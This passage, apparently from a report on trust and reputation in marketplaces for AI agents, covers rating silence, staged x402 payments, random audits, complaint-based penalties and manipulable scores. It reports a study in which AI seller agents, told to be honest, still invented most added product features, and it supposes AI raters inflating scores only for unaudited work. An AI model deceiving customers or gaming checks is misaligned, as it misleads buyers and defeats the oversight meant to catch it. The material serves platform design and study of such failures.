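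The two measures can rank sellers in opposite orders. Suppose sellers A and B each make 100 sales. Seller A gets 60 positive ratings and no negative ones, while seller B gets 85 positive ratings and two negative ones. The usual measure, the share of ratings that are positive, gives seller A 100% and seller B 97.7%. Counting silent buyers, by dividing positive ratings by total sales, gives seller A 60% and seller B 85%.

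Nosko and Tadelis judged the measures by whether buyers returned to eBay after a purchase. Buyers whose seller scored well on the silence measure were more likely to return, but experienced buyers might both return more often and choose better sellers. The search experiment described earlier avoids this problem because eBay chose at random which buyers saw high-scoring sellers first, and those buyers still returned more often. A later study of Airbnb, which Tadelis also cites, had similar findings.

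A missing rating doesn't mean the same thing on every platform. On the Chinese marketplace Taobao, if a seller rates a buyer positively and the buyer doesn't respond, the platform records a positive rating from the buyer too. On eBay, a missing rating is informative only because people decide after each purchase whether to leave one. An AI agent rates every job if its owner has set it to do so, and otherwise rates none. To learn from missing ratings, a platform would have to look for agents that usually leave ratings but skipped a particular seller.

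### What each kind of record proves

eBay later went further for the badge it gives its best sellers. In 2016 it removed most buyer reports from the criteria, as *Designing Quality Certificates* describes, and added direct measures of what sellers do. According to the American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026), eBay thought sellers were losing the badge over problems they couldn't control, such as a courier strike. The new criteria included delivery times from tracking data and how sellers handled unresolved claims.

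Hui, Jin and Liu (2025) explain in *Designing Quality Certificates* that buyers' reports are closer than records to what future buyers care about, but that luck affects these reports, which can discourage sellers from trying harder. A tracking record shows whether a parcel arrived on time, but not whether the buyer liked the contents.

A market for AI agents could use several kinds of record, and each leaves something out.

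| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Completed payment | Money moved from one account to another | Whether the accounts have different owners, and whether the work was any good |
| Repeat purchase | The same account paid again | Whether the buyer was satisfied, had no alternative or was working for the seller |
| Complaint | Somebody objected | Whether the complaint was fair, and how many other buyers noticed nothing wrong |
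| Re-run task | A second attempt gave the same or a different result | Which result was right, if they differ, and whether both attempts made the same mistake |
| Random audit | The checked work was good or bad | The quality of any particular job that nobody checked |

Some basic facts are very easy to check. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, sent one automatic request to each of 910 web hosts that advertised services through x402, the payment system for software described earlier. Only 474 (52%) replied with a working request for payment. Some of the others may have been offline briefly, but a buyer's agent could run this test without relying on anyone's rating.

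### Payments can be staged

Reviewers could be required to prove that they paid the agent they are reviewing. ERC-8004 has an optional field for proof of payment, but almost all reviewers leave it empty. Even a real payment doesn't show that a review is independent, because the buyer and seller may be the same person.

Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. They traced where each account's money came from and where it went.

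| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: an account paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of accounts | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: both accounts belonged to the same linked group, but some money left it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Neither of these | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In one of the internal groups, a single account gave 337 others $40 or $50 each. Those accounts then made 31.6 million payments to one seller, which sent 98% of its income back to the account that had funded the buyers. Repeat purchases would have been a misleading sign of satisfaction here, because the 337 buyers made an average of more than 90,000 payments each.

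The internal payments may be legitimate. A company that runs agents for its customers may fund them all from one account, and those customers may want the service. Of the remaining payments, only $187,861 can be shown to have reached a service listed in the main public catalogue, so the rest may not be genuine. Ling and colleagues conclude that independent trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million, and that blockchain records can't narrow the range.

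Fake trade is also harder to spot among agents than among people. Identical amounts, regular timing and very high volume are suspicious in a human market, but a genuine agent that pays a tenth of a cent per request produces the same pattern. The best remaining test is whether the money ends up with somebody the payer doesn't control.

Faking a payment costs only what a third party keeps. On x402, intermediaries usually cover the network fees, so a fake payment costs the payer almost nothing. Even with those fees included, repeating all 136.7 million payments would cost only about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each. If a marketplace instead kept 10% of every payment, faking 100 jobs would cost $200 at $20 per job, but only ten cents at one cent per job.

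Evidence from hotel reviews suggests that this cost matters. Tadelis describes a study that compared reviews of the same hotels on travel sites that let anybody post and on sites that required a booking. Extreme ratings were more common on the sites that let anybody post, especially for hotels with more local competitors. Proof of payment is therefore more useful for expensive jobs on a platform that charges commission than for tiny payments on an open network. Payment-based rankings such as Anduin's reduce the problem by counting only buyers who also pay providers the relying party already uses.

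### Checking a random sample

Audits provide the most direct evidence of whether a rater's praise is deserved. After a rater has approved some jobs, the platform picks a few at random and has somebody check the work. The rater doesn't know in advance which jobs it will pick, so it can't be careful only with those.

Suppose the strict and lenient raters from the first section each judge 1,000 finished jobs, of which 500 are good. The strict rater approves 475 good jobs and 150 bad ones, and the lenient rater approves 495 good jobs and 450 bad ones. The platform then checks 5% of the approved jobs.

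| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs approved | 625 | 945 |
| Approved jobs checked | 31 | 47 |
| Bad jobs the checks should find, on average | 7 or 8 | 22 |
| True share of approved jobs that are bad | 24% | 48% |
| Typical margin of error (95% confidence) | ±15 points | ±14 points |

These 78 checks would usually show which rater is more lenient, but each estimate is rough. If a share *p* of a rater's approvals are bad and the platform wants a margin of error of *m*, it needs about this many checks:

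1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

| Share of approvals that are bad | Checks for ±10 points | Checks for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 139 |
| 25% | 73 | 289 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 |

Fewer checks are enough to catch a very lenient rater. If the platform checks ten approvals and investigates any rater with three or more bad ones, it will catch the lenient rater 93% of the time. A careful rater, with only 5% bad approvals, will trigger an investigation about 1% of the time.

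How well the platform can predict a rater's judgments depends on the number of jobs it checks, not the share. For a rater with 10,000 approvals, 97 checks cover less than 1% of them. For a rater with 50 approvals, the platform could check every job and still know little about how the rater will judge the next one. Most raters in an open registry would probably have closer to 50 approvals than 10,000. The platform could combine the results for raters that run on the same model, if it can verify which model they use, but their owners may have given them different instructions.

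The platform should also check some of the jobs a rater refuses, because a rater who approves everything looks accurate if nearly all the work it sees is good. In the example, the checks show that about 52% of the 945 jobs the lenient rater approved are good, or 495. If checks on the 55 jobs it refused show that 9% are good, that adds five more. The platform can then work out that this rater approves 99% of good work and 90% of bad work, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.10.

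If raters give scores instead of approvals, the platform can average the difference between a rater's scores and the auditor's, then subtract that average from the rater's future scores. If the differences typically vary by 2 points from job to job, 100 checks measure the rater's average generosity to within about 0.4 points. This adjustment doesn't correct favouritism towards particular agents, which requires a separate sample for each group the rater might favour.

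Audits can also change how raters behave, as the repeated pollution readings in Gujarat did. Their main drawback is cost. If checking a job costs as much as doing it, auditing 5% of jobs adds 5% to the market's costs. Expert work can cost more to check than an agent charges to do it.

### Penalties based on complaints

Complaints are cheaper than audits because customers do the checking. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a complaint-based penalty in a simulated market where AI agents wrote listings for their own products. The agents did not rate one another, but a platform could similarly penalize an agent when customers complain about another agent it recommended.

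Each seller's agent knew some of a product's true features and could add others to its listing. The researchers compared the additions with the full product record, which neither the sellers nor the simulated platform could see. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the added features were false, depending on the model, even though the agents had instructions to be honest. Six wordings of the instruction didn't reliably fix this. The most effective one warned that lying would damage the seller's reputation, but it made a large difference only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four models in the study were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

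In the simulation, a seller's reputation *r* runs from 0 to 1 and recovers slightly each round. The platform then subtracts a penalty based on the share of customers who complain, *D*:

penalty = *c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

Here *τ* is the complaint rate the platform tolerates. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so punishing every complaint would hurt honest sellers. The researchers set *τ* at 7.5%. A seller with complaints from 5% of customers is not penalised, while one with 17.5% is penalised for the 10 percentage points above *τ*. The constant *c* sets how severe the penalty is.

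The *λ* term makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations. The researchers assume that customers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. If *λ* is 3.6 and two sellers have the same excess complaints, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation.

| Rule | Sales that honest sellers kept |
|---|---|
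| Penalty with tolerance | 100% |
| The same penalty without tolerance | 89% |
| Strong penalty for every complaint | 91% |
| Three established reputation rules | 96% each |

The penalty with tolerance also gave the best overall results for all four models, counting both misled customers and honest sellers' lost sales. It worked partly by steering customers away from dishonest sellers. But the penalty alone barely changed what the agents wrote. They became more honest only when a fall in reputation triggered a note telling them to reconsider their recent changes. When the agents kept this note in memory, the share of false additions fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. The note is part of the seller's software, so a real platform would have to rely on owners to add a similar one.

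### When complaints fail

A complaint-based penalty works only if enough customers notice that a seller has misled them. Suppose 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake, and the platform penalizes a seller only when more than 7.5% of all its customers complain. The seller can then mislead 10% of its customers without a penalty if 30% of misled customers complain, and 83% if only 8% of them do.

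AI customers may be particularly easy to mislead. When Yang and colleagues had four models choose between an honest listing and one with invented features, the models picked the dishonest one at least 80% of the time. The experiment didn't test whether the models would notice the problem after buying. An agent that buys a research summary might never find out that a source was invented.

The platform must also choose *τ* and *λ* well. Yang and colleagues estimate the normal rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers who receive the fewest complaints, which works if enough sellers are nearly honest. They assume a particular relationship between reputation and complaints instead of measuring it, and suggest that audits could provide the data. They leave colluding sellers to future work.

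The simulation also has no malicious complaints, which a real market would have. Suppose an honest seller has 200 customers, ten of whom complain by mistake. A competitor could push the complaint rate from 5% to 7.8%, just over the limit, by making six purchases and complaining about all of them. If the seller had 1,000 customers and 50 mistaken complaints, the competitor would need 28 purchases, so small sellers are the easiest to harm.

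Giving complainants a refund or the rater's forfeited stake makes false complaints more attractive. Suppose a successful complaint pays 50 and the platform investigates one in five. A false complaint then earns 40 on average. To deter it, the platform would have to take a deposit of at least 200 from every complainant and keep it when an investigation finds the complaint false, but many honest customers couldn't afford that. The deposit could be much smaller if the platform investigated every complaint. The platform could also use forfeited stakes to pay for audits instead of giving them to complainants. Ordinary customers would then have no financial reward for complaining falsely, though competitors would still have a motive.

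### Why a platform should react less

Any record that brings an agent more business gives its owner a reason to manipulate it. Even audits can be manipulated if owners can bribe auditors or train agents for the kinds of work that auditors check. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) suggests giving manipulable records less weight than they seem to deserve.

They build on their model of muddled information, in which a score mixes natural quality with gaming. The platform estimates quality by multiplying the score by a weight *w* and adding a constant, and owners game more when *w* is higher. If natural quality and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated, and gaming responds one-for-one to the weight, the platform's average squared error is

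(1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴

The first part is the error from reacting too little to real differences in quality, and the second is the error from gaming.

| Weight on the score | How the platform might arrive at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignore the score | 1.00 |
| 1 | Assume nobody games it | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Keep adjusting to the latest data until the weight stops changing | 0.32 |
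| 0.59 | Commit to the weight with the lowest error | 0.29 |

Trusting the score completely is as bad as ignoring it. A platform that learns from experience would lower the weight it gives the score to 0.68, the level justified by the data. But it can do better by lowering the weight slightly further, which wastes very little information and makes gaming less worthwhile, so the scores themselves become more accurate.

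This policy is hard to keep to. When the weight is 0.59, owners game less, and an analyst looking at the new data would recommend raising it to 0.74. If the platform followed that advice, owners would game more and the advantage would disappear. Owners must therefore be able to see that the platform is keeping the weight at 0.59. *Data Regulation in Credit Markets* (2024) makes a similar point about lenders, who limit their use of manipulable data when borrowers can see how much they collect, but tend to use everything when borrowers can't.

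A large marketplace can commit to underusing scores more easily than an open market can. If thousands of relying parties use the same registry, no single party gains by underusing the registry's scores, because one party's choice hardly affects how much owners game them. For this reason, Frankel and Kartik expect competing decision-makers to settle on the less accurate weight.

When a platform has several records, they recommend reducing the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. Random audits should therefore count for more than payment totals, and payments that carry a commission should count for more than those that don't. A platform might, however, value gaming ability, for example because an owner who prepares an agent carefully for audits might also prepare it carefully for customers' jobs. Such a platform should reduce the weight less, or even increase it. In the example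 above, increasing the weight is worthwhile when gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the platform wants to measure.

### Where opinions are still needed

Some outcomes become known too late to help anyone judge an agent. An agent that plans a building's maintenance may make a mistake that nobody discovers for ten years, and by then the agent's owner will probably have replaced the model several times. Even a recent record can mislead if the owner has since changed the model or its instructions. A rater who has just examined the current version may know more about it than someone who has read the agent's whole record.

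Records are also slow to show the risk of rare disasters. If an agent has completed 100 jobs without deleting a database, its true rate of such accidents could still be as high as 3%. It would take about 3,000 jobs without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. An expert who notices that the agent has unnecessary permission to delete files can give a useful warning long before then.

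Other outcomes can never be observed. Nobody learns how a rejected agent would have performed, or whether a company that followed its agent's advice would have done better by ignoring it. Some work, such as a speech or a design, has no result that can settle whether it was good, so the opinions of people who understand the work are the best evidence available.

A platform can still use records to decide whose opinions to trust on work that auditors can't check. If audits show that a rater scores jobs 2 points too high, the platform can subtract 2 points from its ratings of jobs that can't be audited. This assumes that the rater is equally generous in both cases, but a rater that can tell which kinds of work the platform never checks could inflate its ratings only for that work.
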